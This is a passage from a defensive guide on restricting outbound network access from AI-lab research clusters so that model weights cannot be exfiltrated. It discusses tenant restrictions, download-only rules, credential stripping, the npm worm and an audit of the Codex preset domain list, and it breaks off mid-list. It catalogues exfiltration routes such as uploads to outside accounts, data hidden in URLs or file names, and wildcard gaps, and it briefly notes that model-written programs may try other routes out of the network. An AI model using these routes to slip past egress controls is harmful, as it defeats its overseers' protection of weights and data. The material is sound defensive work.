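Some jobs have to write to a code host, for example to save results in the laboratory's own repository. A tenant restriction limits a shared service to the laboratory's own accounts. GitHub's version became generally available in September 2025 (GitHub, *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available*, 2025). The laboratory's proxy adds a `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise` header containing the laboratory's enterprise ID to each request, and GitHub refuses requests from accounts outside that enterprise.

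A company with several GitHub enterprises can list up to 20 enterprise IDs in one header, according to GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025). But the troubleshooting table in GitHub's documentation still describes an error for headers with more than one ID, so an operator who needs several should test such a header before relying on it.

GitHub documents the limits of the restriction:

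- It works only for customers with Enterprise Managed Users, where the company creates and controls the accounts.
- The proxy must decrypt the traffic and overwrite any copy of the header that the job has already added. Otherwise the job could name an enterprise of its own choice, or GitHub could receive two headers and return an error.
- It doesn't cover SSH or Codespaces, GitHub's rented development machines. GitHub advises blocking those addresses entirely.
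- Anyone can still read public repositories without logging in. Researchers need this for open-source code, but tampered software can also use it to collect instructions.

The enterprise's audit log also records each refusal. The record has no user name, but it can include a network address, and the proxy's log can show which job made the request. An outside account's token is rare enough in a research pod to justify an immediate alert.

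Staff who contribute to open-source projects may need their personal accounts. For them, GitHub suggests a separate network where the proxy doesn't add the header. A laboratory can do this for laptops, but the separate network should have no connection to the research cluster.

GitHub also sells a version with data residency, which gives each company its own subdomain of `GHE.com`. A plain host entry for that subdomain covers only that company, so the operator doesn't need the header or decryption. A cluster that uses such a subdomain and gets public code from an internal copy can drop `github.com` from its allowlist.

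### Package and container registries

Package registries are easier to restrict because installing software mostly involves downloading. For PyPI, pip downloads from `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, while publishers upload to `upload.pypi.org`. An allowlist that names only the two download hosts therefore blocks the upload host, but a wildcard entry for `*.pypi.org` allows it.

Publishers and installers use the same host on npm, the JavaScript registry, so the operator needs a rule on HTTP methods as well as hosts. If only GET and HEAD are permitted, jobs can install packages but can't publish them. The installer also sends a list of the job's packages by POST for a security check. That check will fail under this rule, but one setting turns it off. Container registries also work under this rule, because downloading an image uses GET and HEAD.

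#### The npm compromise of 2025

In September 2025, attackers used registries and a code host together. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a self-replicating program that compromised more than 500 npm packages. The program searched infected machines for credentials, mainly GitHub tokens and keys for the three largest cloud services. It sent them to a server the attacker controlled and published them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm with stolen credentials and added itself to more packages. Fortinet, a firewall vendor, describes a second wave first reported on 24 November.

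Default deny would have blocked the attacker's own server. CISA advised organisations to block `webhook.site` and watch their firewall logs for other domains, but a cluster with default deny already blocks that domain. The allowlist would have helped much less against the uploads to GitHub and npm, since many organisations permit both.

A rule that separates downloads from uploads would have stopped both uploads, because the infected jobs needed only to install software. A tenant restriction is less certain to have worked. The program had just collected its victims' GitHub tokens and probably used them, so some of the receiving accounts may have belonged to the victims. Under a tenant restriction, GitHub would still accept a token stolen from the laboratory's own enterprise. But GitHub doesn't let managed users create public repositories, which would have protected such a laboratory.

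This is weaker evidence about the theft of weights. CISA doesn't report whether any victim was an AI laboratory or had an allowlist, and the program took credentials, which are much smaller than model weights. But a stolen key to cloud storage could still give a thief access to the weights.

CISA also told organisations to search their internal package stores for infected versions. A mirror that has downloaded a bad version can keep serving it after npm has removed it, so the operator needs a way to delete packages from the mirror quickly.

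### Model hubs, and requests without credentials

Researchers use Hugging Face to get open models and public datasets. An unrestricted allowlist entry for `huggingface.co` also lets anyone on the cluster with a free account upload a model. Because the site is designed to store model files, a thief would not have to disguise or split the weights, and a large upload would look like normal use.

As with registries, the operator can permit only GET and HEAD requests. Some tools list the files in a dataset with a POST request, so the operator should test the common libraries first. The proxy can also restrict requests to the paths of models the laboratory has approved.

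As a second control, an operator can have the proxy remove credential headers and cookies from every request to a host that jobs only need to read, whatever the request's method or path. Uploading to a stranger's account requires a credential for that account, which the job normally sends in a header or cookie. Without it, GitHub and Hugging Face treat the job as an anonymous visitor, who can download public files but can't upload anything.

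GitHub limits anonymous users to 60 API requests an hour per IP address, and all jobs behind a proxy share its address. Some models also require the user to accept a licence before downloading. The proxy can solve both problems by removing any credentials the job sent and then adding the laboratory's own read-only token, which the job never holds.

Removing credentials doesn't prevent uploads to services that accept anonymous submissions, or uploads through links that contain their own permission. Cloud storage services can issue such links, and anyone who has one can upload until it expires. Storage therefore needs a rule that limits where data can go.

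### Cloud storage

Training jobs usually use cloud storage to read datasets of many terabytes and to save copies of the model every few hours. Operators often permit this storage with a wildcard such as `*.amazonaws.com`, because one job may use several buckets (named divisions of the storage) and the tools also contact related hosts. PromptArmor warns against such wildcards, since any Amazon customer can create an address that matches.

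An allowlist entry can name a single bucket rather than a whole storage service, because the large providers give each bucket or storage account its own host name. This works with a proxy that reads only host names, although such a proxy can't confirm that the encrypted request is for the same bucket. The operator must also keep the provider's general storage address off the list, because jobs can use it to reach every bucket by path. When the laboratory deletes a bucket, the operator must remove its entry at the same time, because some services then let another customer take the name.

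Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* describes a tenant restriction in which the administrator of an egress proxy adds an `X-Goog-Allowed-Resources` header to requests, containing the encoded IDs of the permitted organisations. Google Cloud checks each request for the header and refuses access to any other organisation's resources, even if the user has permission to open them, as an employee would with a personal account. The restriction depends on all traffic to Google Cloud going through the proxy.

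A strict setting would also block public datasets, which usually sit in other organisations' buckets. Google Cloud's *Examples of organization restrictions* includes a setting that limits jobs to the laboratory's own organisation but still lets them read from Cloud Storage elsewhere. This suits jobs that handle public data, but the strict setting is better for jobs that hold unreleased weights. A bucket's owner can log the file names requested from it, so a job could send out small amounts of data in those names.

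#### Rules on the private link

Many clusters reach storage over a private link. That traffic doesn't pass through the egress proxy, so the proxy can't add a header to it. The operator has to put the rule on the link instead. On Amazon's cloud, this is an endpoint policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*",
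    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid" }
    }
  }]
}
```

The asterisks after `Principal` and `Resource` match everything, but the condition limits access to buckets that belong to the laboratory's organisation. If the operator doesn't write a policy, Amazon's default lets jobs reach any bucket that accepts their credentials, including buckets outside the organisation.

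The condition will also block some buckets that Amazon owns, including one where its container registry stores parts of its images. Image downloads may fail until the operator adds an exception for that bucket.

On Microsoft's cloud, a private storage endpoint leads to one named storage account, which avoids part of the problem. OpenAI ran its research clusters on that cloud when it recommended private links in 2024. An operator who follows the same advice on Amazon's cloud gets the shorter allowlist but also has to write the policy.

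### Linwei Ding's personal cloud account

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer who worked on the company's data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he took more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of those chips into one supercomputer.

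The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding uploaded more than 500 files at intervals over almost a year. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* also alleges that he concealed the copying from Google's data loss prevention systems, which look for confidential material in outgoing files.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025, a superseding indictment replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the evidence didn't show Ding intended or knew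 his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge called the thefts "systematic" and "brazen" at sentencing on 1 September. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months and that the government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

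An allowlist of hosts could hardly have prevented these uploads, because they went to Google Cloud, which Google's own engineers need to do their jobs. Only the account distinguished a theft from normal work. A tenant restriction checks the account, so it doesn't have to recognise the files as confidential, which the content scanning allegedly failed to do. Limits on upload volume would not have helped much, since 500 documents are very small compared with a model.

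The case is less informative about research clusters. Ding took documents, not weights, and the indictment describes copying on his work laptop. The Justice Department's releases don't describe the outbound controls Google had at the time, so it is unclear whether Google lacked such a restriction or had one that exempted Ding. A research cluster should be easier to protect than a laptop because its jobs use a limited set of storage accounts, while an engineer may have good reasons to contact many from a laptop.

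### Experiment trackers

Researchers use experiment trackers to watch a run from anywhere and compare it with earlier ones. A rule that restricts HTTP methods doesn't help with a hosted tracker, because every legitimate use is an upload. An allowlist entry that names only the tracker's domain permits uploads to any customer's account, including uploads of saved model files.

If a team insists on a hosted logging product instead of an internal server, the operator can buy a version with its own host name from some vendors, so that the allowlist entry covers only one customer.

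Another option is a relay, a small internal server that holds the account's key and forwards the jobs' measurements. It accepts only numbers, under names on a fixed list. If a job sends 50 numbers of four bytes every ten seconds, about 1.7 megabytes leave per day. At that rate, a thief who replaced every measurement with stolen data would need about 25 years to send the 16-gigabyte model from the fine-tuning example. The hosted charts would no longer include sample outputs and pictures, which many researchers want, so the operator may need an internal tracker for those anyway.

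### Document services

A job seldom needs a document service. Clusters usually permit one for convenience, such as to let a script write results into a shared spreadsheet or read data-labelling instructions. Permitting `google.com` or `docs.google.com` also lets a job send data to any document, form or folder that strangers have opened to submissions.

Allowing only GET requests doesn't protect the operator here. PromptArmor points out that a stranger's form can receive data through an ordinary GET request, because the web address can contain the answers. In general, download-only rules work on a site that ignores extra text in an address or shows it only to a trusted owner, but not on a site that passes the text to one of its customers.

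The best rule is to leave online document and spreadsheet services off the allowlist. A researcher can export a document to internal storage once, or a scheduled job outside the cluster can copy finished results from internal storage into a spreadsheet.

### Hosted AI interfaces

Evaluation jobs often send text to another company's model to grade answers or compare results. Every request is a POST containing free text, and the job's API key determines which account receives it. If the key belongs to a stranger, the text goes to the stranger's account, where it may appear in the history. Some providers also store files for their customers, or let the model search the web and run programs on request. A job can use web search or these programs to reach sites that the cluster blocks.

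The narrowest workable rule is to route jobs' API calls through a gateway inside the cluster. The gateway removes any API key a job sends and adds the laboratory's own. It allows only the text-generation endpoint, so jobs can't store files, and it refuses requests that turn on web access or other tools. It also keeps a copy of the text, because a reviewer can't tell what left the cluster from byte counts alone.

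The gateway has to parse each provider's format, so it needs an update whenever a provider adds a feature. It should reject options it doesn't recognise, because otherwise a new web tool could become available to every job on the day the provider releases it.

Even with these measures, a job can put secrets into a prompt. The secrets would reach the provider under the laboratory's own account, where a contract applies and a thief would need to break in to read them. For jobs that hold unreleased weights, a grading model inside the cluster is safer, if it is good enough for the task.

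### An audit of the Codex preset list

Codex customers who turn on internet access for the agent can choose a preset called "Common dependencies", a list of domains that software projects often need. OpenAI publishes the full list, which had 71 entries on 9 May 2026.

The table sorts them by what a stranger can do on each domain:

- An entry is upload-capable if anyone can open an account at a service on that domain, and the service exists partly to store its users' files, packages or code.
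- It is download-only if the site's operator decides what appears there and a stranger has no ordinary way to store anything.
- It is unclear if neither description fits, for example because a person must approve each new publisher or because the domain also has forums.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify whether an entry covers subdomains. The table assumes it does, because Python packages come from `files.pythonhosted.org` and the list contains only `pythonhosted.org`. The classification is based on what each service offers the public, not on test uploads through Codex.

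| Class | Kind of site | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload-capable | Code hosts | bitbucket.org, github.com, gitlab.com, launchpad.net, ppa.launchpad.net, sourceforge.net, visualstudio.com | 7 |
| Upload-capable | Package registries open to new publishers | archlinux.org, cocoapods.org, crates.io, hex.pm, npmjs.com, npmjs.org, nuget.org, packagecloud.io, pub.dev, pypi.org, rubygems.org | 11 |
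| Upload-capable | Container registries | docker.com, docker.io, gcr.io, ghcr.io, quay.io | 5 |
| Upload-capable | Cloud and office services | azure.com, google.com, microsoft.com | 3 |
| Unclear | Project sites with forums, wikis or bug trackers | alpinelinux.org, apache.org, centos.org, debian.org, eclipse.org, fedoraproject.org, ruby-lang.org, rubyonrails.org, swift.org, ubuntu.com | 10 |
| Unclear | Company sites with hosted products | anaconda.com, hashicorp.com, oracle.com | 3 |
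| Unclear | Registries that approve publishers | cpan.org, gradle.org, haskell.org | 3 |
| Unclear | Registries that record links or front another registry | bower.io, packagist.org, yarnpkg.com | 3 |
| Unclear | Go services that fetch code on request | golang.org, goproxy.io, pkg.go.dev | 3 |
| Unclear | Closed service | rubyforge.org | 1 |
| Download-only | Sites that only hand out files or pages | apt.llvm.org, continuum.io, dot.net, dotnet.microsoft.com, githubusercontent.com, java.com, java.net, jcenter.bintray.com, json-schema.org, json.schemastore.org, k8s.io, maven.org, mcr.microsoft.com, metacpan.org, nodejs.org, packages.microsoft.com, pypa.io, pypi.python.org, pythonhosted.org, rustup.rs, rvm.io, spring.io | 22 |

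That makes 26 entries that accept uploads, 23 unclear ones and 22 that are download-only. More than a third of the list accepts uploads from strangers' accounts, and about two thirds would if every unclear entry did too.

Some of the classifications are debatable. `githubusercontent.com` counts as download-only because GitHub states that the domain serves data and doesn't accept any, though anyone with a GitHub account can supply the files. RubyForge closed in 2014, so its entry is useless, but whoever controls the domain could still receive data from agents that use the preset.

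The broadest entries are the most dangerous. Customers of Microsoft's cloud can give rented machines names under `azure.com`, so an agent allowed to reach that domain may be able to contact a stranger's server. Limiting the agent to GET requests doesn't stop it from sending data there, because the server can record the URL of each request. The limit does block the usual way of publishing to the registries. It would also block ordinary Git downloads, unless Codex makes an exception that OpenAI doesn't mention.

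If allowlist entries include subdomains, `microsoft.com` already covers `dotnet.microsoft.com`, `mcr.microsoft.com` and `packages.microsoft.com`, so listing them separately makes no difference. Deleting `microsoft.com` and keeping these three, which are download-only, would remove a destination that accepts uploads, and most builds would probably still work.

OpenAI designed the preset for customers who write software in many languages, not for clusters that hold model weights. A long list spares those customers many failed installations. OpenAI turns internet access off by default, warns that it can expose code and secrets, and offers an empty list as an alternative. However, setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent starts, so the allowlist doesn't restrict a tampered package that runs during setup.

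Copying the preset to a research cluster would permit far more than the jobs need. An image build that installs only Python packages needs two of the 71 entries, `pypi.org` and `pythonhosted.org`, and `pypi.org` should be an exact name to exclude the upload host. To settle an unclear entry that a job needs, somebody opens an account on the site and looks for a way to store a file or text. Checking all 23 unclear entries at ten minutes each would take about four hours.

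## Why the list keeps growing

An image build that installs only Python packages can start with two allowlist entries. A few years later, its list will probably be much longer, even if every addition was justified. People have stronger reasons to add entries than to remove them, and outside services keep changing the hosts they use.

### Who asks for changes

Suppose the proxy refuses a researcher's download. She loses the afternoon, but she knows which host she needs and can send a precise request. Once the operator approves it, her job runs. If nobody uses the host six months later, removing the entry would make the cluster slightly safer, but no particular person would notice. If the removal breaks a forgotten job, the operator hears about it the same day.

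Operators delete unused files more readily than unused allowlist entries, because a full disk stops people working, while an unused entry only takes up one line in a file. According to the University of Michigan's *Policies* for its Armis2 cluster, for example, the system deletes scratch files that nobody has accessed for 60 days.

Requests for entries can begin before an allowlist exists. Since 2022, engineers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, have been discussing whether to put an allowlist on a proxy that gives their internal machines access to outside sites. In the public discussion, *Maybe restrict domains accessible by webproxy*, one of the first people to reply preferred to have no list, but asked that any list include two domains that supply software for the statistics language R.

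In its reply, the research team mentioned package installers, code hosts, pre-trained models and a "long tail" of dataset sites, and objected that people would have to file a request for a site they might hardly use again. Entries for one-off needs are especially likely to stay, because once researchers have the file, they have no reason to think about the entry again.

In February 2025, Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) introduced a filter that blocked Hugging Face. NSCC's *Update on Cybersecurity Enhancement* (2025) reports "numerous requests" about the block, and the centre soon permitted Hugging Face's services and URLs without restriction. Most of the people who complained probably wanted only to download models. Unrestricted access may be sensible for a public research machine, but on a cluster with unreleased weights it would also permit uploads to strangers' accounts.

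### One approval, several hosts

Approving one tool can mean adding several entries. For example, Globus, a tool for moving large research datasets, needs four of the ready-made firewall rules that Stanford University offers its staff. One of the four permits connections to any address unless somebody replaces "any" with a list of remote systems.

The length of the list also depends on choices that people rarely think of as network decisions, such as the operating system. For *ParallelCluster, External Destinations & Firewall Rules* (2025), the consultancy BioTeam sent traffic from ParallelCluster, Amazon's tool for building computing clusters on its cloud, through a proxy and read the log. Building a machine image on Ubuntu Linux contacted a host on Amazon's content delivery network and 11 hosts outside Amazon's services, including one at Intel with "analytics" in its name. The same build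 on Red Hat Enterprise Linux contacted only one outside host. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so the true numbers may be higher. Even so, an operator who chooses a base system that contacts fewer hosts may avoid about ten requests.

### Hugging Face moves its files

An operator can also have to add entries for a service that the cluster already uses. Hugging Face, for example, has been moving its large files from Git LFS to a newer storage system called Xet. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* shows that a download request to `huggingface.co` now redirects to `cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co`, which serves files from Xet to programs written for Git LFS. If the allowlist contains only `huggingface.co`, the download fails after the redirect.

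*Download via Xet*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, includes a timeline of the changes. A forum user who may not work for Hugging Face wrote it.

| Date | What changed | New names for an exact-name list |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Staff listed regional hosts for large files | `cdn-lfs-us-1.hf.co`, `cdn-lfs-eu-1.hf.co` |
| February 2025 | Staff explained that downloads could go through the bridge | `cas-bridge.xethub.hf.co` |
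| April 2025 | A new download program used Xet directly | `cas-server.xethub.hf.co`, `transfer.xethub.hf.co` |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face published a table of hosts for firewall operators and removed the bridge and several older names from its documentation | Nine current names in total |

Another thread, *How to get a list of all Huggingface download redirections to whitelist?*, confirms the April 2025 step. The person announcing the new program told users they would have to allow two more hosts.

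An operator who added each name when a download failed, and never removed any, would have at least twelve entries by July 2026. Nine are current, and three are older names that are no longer in the table. Nobody would complain about those three, because unused entries don't make jobs fail.

The hosts a cluster needs can also depend on a model's region. A user in the United States, whose office firewall permitted the American file host, reported in *Lfs forcing to cdn-lfs-eu-1 endpoint* that one model's files came from the European host. The model's page had a label for the EU region. A month of logging on one cluster could easily miss the European host if nobody downloaded a model with that label.

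With an internal model store, only the fetching machine's list has to follow these changes.

### Wildcards stop the requests

The reply in *Download via Xet* recommends permitting `hf.co` and `huggingface.co` with all their subdomains, if local policy allows it. This replaces nine entries with two, and Hugging Face's next storage change probably won't break anything. But the rule also permits every host Hugging Face later adds under those domains, whatever its purpose.

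Hugging Face at least controls the names under its own domains. *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations*, which the data-software company Cloudera wrote for its customers, contains an entry for `*.cloudfront.net`. CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network, gives each site a customer sets up a name under that domain, so a stranger can create a server that the entry permits. A copy stored in September 2025 already had the wildcard. By May 2026 the list also named ten Hugging Face hosts but still included the wildcard, perhaps because nobody could be sure which downloads relied on it.

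Exact names can be hard to review. BioTeam found `d1uj6qtbmh3dt5.cloudfront.net` in its log and warned that a security reviewer would struggle to tell whose site it is. A reviewer who sees several such names may well approve a wildcard instead.

Wildcards also make the number of entries misleading. Replacing nine names with one wildcard appears to shorten the list, but it lets jobs reach more hosts. A monthly count should list wildcards separately.

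### Entries made in a hurry

Suppose a training run stops at 2 a.m. on a Saturday because a licence check has moved to a new host. The engineer on call gets it working again by adding an entry for the whole cluster, with "fix run" as the reason. A year later, a reviewer finds the entry, which has no owner and no useful explanation, and leaves it in place because deleting it might stop something important.

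Once a host is reachable, other programs can start using it without anyone filing a request, so removing it can break jobs whose owners never knew the entry existed. This happened on a larger scale with Wikimedia's proxy, which engineers had set up mainly so that servers could fetch operating-system packages. Other teams came to depend on it for different purposes, partly because a firewall blocked their usual routes. When one engineer looked at the traffic, he found that most of the domains, apart from those for package updates, were Wikimedia's own, which jobs should have reached internally.

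Nobody appears to have published data on how many emergency entries remain after the emergency ends. The argument for this cause is therefore based on the incentives and on examples like Wikimedia's, where people came to rely on temporary or narrow access.

### Lists that other people wrote

Operators often start by copying a list from a vendor, a colleague or another team, because writing one from logs takes weeks. The copy includes entries for tools the new cluster doesn't use.

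Three of the Hugging Face entries in Cloudera's Model Hub list end in fragments such as `http_access allow hf_xet`, a command from Squid's settings, so somebody probably pasted them from a working configuration. Of the 11 Hugging Face entries in the May list, five match Hugging Face's table of July 2026, five are names that the table omits, and one is the CloudFront wildcard. The list also lacks four hosts that are in the table. A customer who copied it that summer would have permitted several useless names and still needed to request more hosts.

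Some entries come with a product before anyone asks for them. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, Claude Science enables groups of research database domains by default. Members can turn them off unless their organisation manages the list. These defaults help scientists who don't want to configure a firewall, but a laboratory that adopts the product also adopts Anthropic's judgement about which databases to permit.

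If an organisation sets up its own package mirror, the same product removes the corresponding outside hosts from every member's list. When the organisation manages the allowlist, those hosts stay unreachable even if somebody switches them back on. A research cluster could likewise delete the entries a mirror replaces in the same change that opens the mirror.

### Where the size settles

If additions continue at a steady rate, the size of a list depends on how long entries stay. The relation is known in the theory of queues as Little's law:

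entries on the list = additions per month × average lifetime in months

If operators add four entries a month and remove 1% of the existing ones each month, the average entry lasts 100 months and the list tends towards 4 × 100 = 400 entries. At that size, operators also remove four entries a month, so the list stops growing.

Suppose a cluster's list gains four entries a month, and each entry lapses after six months unless somebody renews it. If people renew half of the entries that come due, all entries last six months, half last another six, a quarter last six more, and so on. The average lifetime is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months, so the list tends towards 4 × 12 = 48 entries. These rates are illustrative.

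| Time since the list was empty | 1% removed each month | Six-month expiry, half renewed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23 | 24 |
| 1 year | 45 | 36 |
| 2 years | 86 | 45 |
| 5 years | 181 | 48 |
| 10 years | 280 | 48 |
| Eventually | 400 | 48 |

Expiry shortens the list only a little in the first year, leaving, for example, 36 entries instead of 45, so an operator might reasonably wonder whether the renewal emails were worth it. Most of the benefit comes later, when a list without expiry has become too long for anyone to read carefully.

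The calculation assumes that every entry is equally likely to be renewed, but people will renew some entries every time. If one addition in eight is permanent, the list will have 30 permanent entries after five years, while the rest level off near 42, for a total of about 72. That is still well below 181, but the list would keep growing by about six entries a year.

Four additions a month can come from only a few requests, because one request can add many entries. Approving one service with nine hosts every two months adds 4.5 entries a month. Halving the rate of additions halves the list's final size under either rule, so keeping internal copies of popular services shortens the list even if nobody changes how entries expire.

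### What people have counted

No AI laboratory appears to have published the size of its research cluster's allowlist, and no university seems to have published such a count at several dates. Michigan's policies for Armis2, a cluster for sensitive data, cover job limits and storage but don't list permitted domains. AI4D-IASC's *External HPC Systems* does list the outside computing centres that users of Trixie, a Canadian research cluster, may connect to. New requests go through public issues, which leave a visible record of who wanted what. The list covers connections to other clusters, not the general web.

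The nearest thing to a record of one allowlist over time comes from a vendor. Cloudera's *AMPs in airgapped environment with Proxy* lists the hosts customers should permit for the company's ready-made machine-learning projects. A copy stored in March 2025 had 13 entries. A copy stored that October at another address on Cloudera's site had 20, including all of the original 13. Five of the seven additions were for Hugging Face, and one of these, `*.hf.co`, makes three of the others redundant.

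Both copies are of advice from one vendor, Cloudera, and their dates show when somebody stored the pages, not when Cloudera edited them. The comparison supports the idea that vendors add hosts more readily than they delete them, but it doesn't show how many entries customers installed or whether they later removed any.

BioTeam's test suggests that the software's requirements can also shrink. The consultant who ran it had done similar tests years earlier, and was surprised by how few outside hosts ParallelCluster needed in 2025. On Amazon Linux, the running cluster needed none outside Amazon's own services. Operators can therefore shorten the list if they repeat the test and delete hosts that no longer appear. However, BioTeam tested only the cluster software, and noted that the cluster's users would need much more, such as code repositories, licence servers and Python packages.

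Studies of firewalls mostly examine rule sets at one moment, so they can't show how the rules accumulated. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked 37 corporate rule sets and found that the more complex ones tended to contain more errors. Wool's larger 2010 follow-up, which covered two vendors' products, found the same relation. This supports keeping rules few and simple, and it probably applies to clusters, since people make the same kinds of mistakes in both. But complexity may also reflect larger networks that need more rules.

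### One permissive entry is enough

A long list matters partly because each entry is another chance to permit an upload-capable destination. Suppose one entry in ten is upload-capable. The chance that none of *n* entries accepts uploads is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that at least one entry allows uploads is 65% with 10 entries and over 99% with 50. In the example above, expiry cuts the expected number of upload-capable entries from 40 to about 5, but a thief may need only one.

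Checking each entry before approval can matter more than keeping the list short. If reviewers cut the share of upload-capable entries to one in a hundred, a list of 50 would have a 39% chance of containing at least one, which is lower than the chance for a list of 10 at the original rate.

The formula assumes that entries are independent. Real lists are likely to include an upload-capable service sooner than it predicts, because researchers ask early for popular services such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which accept uploads. In OpenAI's preset list for Codex, 26 of 71 entries were upload-capable. At that rate, ten entries chosen at random would include at least one upload-capable service about 99% of the time.

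Websites offer the best large-scale evidence on this point. A Content Security Policy is a set of rules that a website sends to visitors' browsers, often including a list of the sites from which pages may load scripts. If an attacker inserts code into a page, the policy should stop the browser from running it. The protection fails if a permitted site offers a file or service that the attacker can use to run code anyway.

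In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched a Google corpus of about 100 billion pages for Content Security Policies. They found policies on 1,680,867 hosts and tested the distinct ones with automatic checks. An attacker who could insert code could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies, including some that failed because of settings other than the allowlist. According to the summary of a later HITB talk, *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, 75.81% were open to attack because of the allowlist itself. The 2016 paper also reported that 14 of the 15 domains most often permitted for scripts hosted something an attacker could use.

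The way these lists failed carries over to research clusters. The people who wrote them judged a site by its reputation or by the one file they needed, and overlooked everything else the same host offered. The percentages don't carry over, because a website's list controls which scripts may come in, while a cluster's list controls where jobs may connect. A cluster operator can also put a proxy in front of a permitted site to refuse uploads, but a site owner has no such control over visitors' browsers.

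In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the website policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over a longer period. They described site operators' long struggle to introduce restrictions on content, and found that attackers could use expired or mistyped domains to defeat some lists that looked secure. Clusters face the same risk because a proxy matches a domain name regardless of who owns it. If a small vendor closes and lets its domain lapse, the proxy will allow traffic to whoever registers it next. Typing errors can also persist if the operator adds the correct name after a download fails and nobody deletes the wrong one.

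### Refusing has costs too

An operator could stop the growth by refusing almost every request, but people then find other ways to work. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefit to themselves and their employer, and they were willing to make only a limited amount of effort. This limit is the compliance budget, and each burdensome rule uses up some of it.

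Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at one large multinational. Some employees cared about security but felt unable to follow the official rules, so they devised their own substitutes, which the security team had not designed and may not have known about.

Both studies rely on what office staff reported, and neither measured network rules or data leaving a company. Researchers with deadlines are still likely to respond in a similar way. The studies provide little evidence about tampered packages or model-written programs, which may try another route out of the network whether or not the rules are reasonable. A faster approval process is unlikely to help with those.

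Under the official plan in Wikimedia's discussion, engineers would base the first list on about three months of logs, and users would propose additions. While waiting for an addition, users could download a file to their own computer and copy it across. One user expected additions to take at least a day or two. Others objected that copying large files through a laptop was painful, particularly from a café or over a mobile connection. Downloads made this way would also bypass the proxy's log, so the security team would have no record of where the files came from.

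A later Wikimedia proposal gave strict lists to machines with predictable needs and left the analytics machines unrestricted "for now". This order is reasonable, since a certificate server is much easier to restrict than a researcher's workspace, but the machines where people run the widest range of outside software would get a list last. The task is still open, with low priority.

Some research clusters have since opened up. Compute nodes on the Maestro cluster at the Institut Pasteur, a French biomedical research centre, once had no internet access. According to the institute's *Internet Access on Maestro*, every node can now make web connections through a proxy, subject to the institute's general restrictions. The proxy logs the user, the destination and the number of bytes. The institute notes that there is no easy way to know beforehand whether a tool will need the internet. The University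 of Manchester went further, withdrawing its cluster proxy in June 2023 and letting compute nodes connect directly, according to its *Proxy (for web downloads)*.

These clusters serve general university research, where open access may be worth the risk. A laboratory with unreleased weights has to reduce the need for allowlist entries instead. One Wikimedia engineer argued that an internal package store was more urgent than the allowlist, and estimated that it would eliminate 99% of proxy use other than operating-system updates. A colleague agreed that the store would help a lot but thought the proxy could be restricted before it was ready. For a cluster that holds weights, the colleague has the better case, provided that the store follows soon. Otherwise the first months of enforcement will produce a long list of package sites that somebody will later have to remove.

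## Reviewing requests and removing old entries

An unnecessary allowlist entry is easiest to prevent when someone requests it, before any job depends on the host. If the request is precise, a reviewer may need only ten minutes to narrow the entry or find a way to do without it. A year later, the reviewer would have to find out which jobs use the host and persuade their owners to change them.

### What a request has to state

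A request needs six facts. The table fills them in for the licence server that the fine-tuning job uses.

| Field | Answer a reviewer can use | Answer to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Fine-tuning jobs that run the profiler | "Research" |
| Exact host | `licence.example.com`, port 443 | "The vendor's site" |
| Direction | Sends a machine identifier, receives a licence | "Both" |
| Data volume | About 10 kilobytes an hour each way | "Small" |
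| Duration | Until the contract ends on 30 June | "Permanent" |
| Owner | A named researcher, with her team as backup | A shared mailbox |

An ordinary allowlist entry doesn't limit how much data a job sends, but the expected volume given in the request is still useful because someone can later compare it with the proxy's log. A job that was expected to send 10 kilobytes an hour but sends 10 gigabytes needs an explanation.

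The proxy already has the job and host for each connection it refuses, so the link in its refusal message can open a form with both fields filled in, which also prevents typing errors. GitLab's *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* has a related goal for the company's coding agents. It proposes logging blocked connections and showing them to users so they can adjust their settings.

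The drawback is that a researcher can now request a host without knowing what it is, so the form should ask her to explain in a sentence why the job needs it. If she can't, the reviewer should report the refused connection to the security team, because a tampered package may have attempted it.

### Six questions, in order

The reviewer starts with the question most likely to make the entry unnecessary. The later ones reduce what an approved entry permits.

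1. Is there a mirror? If an internal copy has the file, the reviewer replies with its address and closes the request. If not, somebody may be able to import the file once.
2. Can it be download-only? Some services use separate hosts for downloads and uploads. For the others, a proxy that decrypts the traffic can refuse requests that send data.
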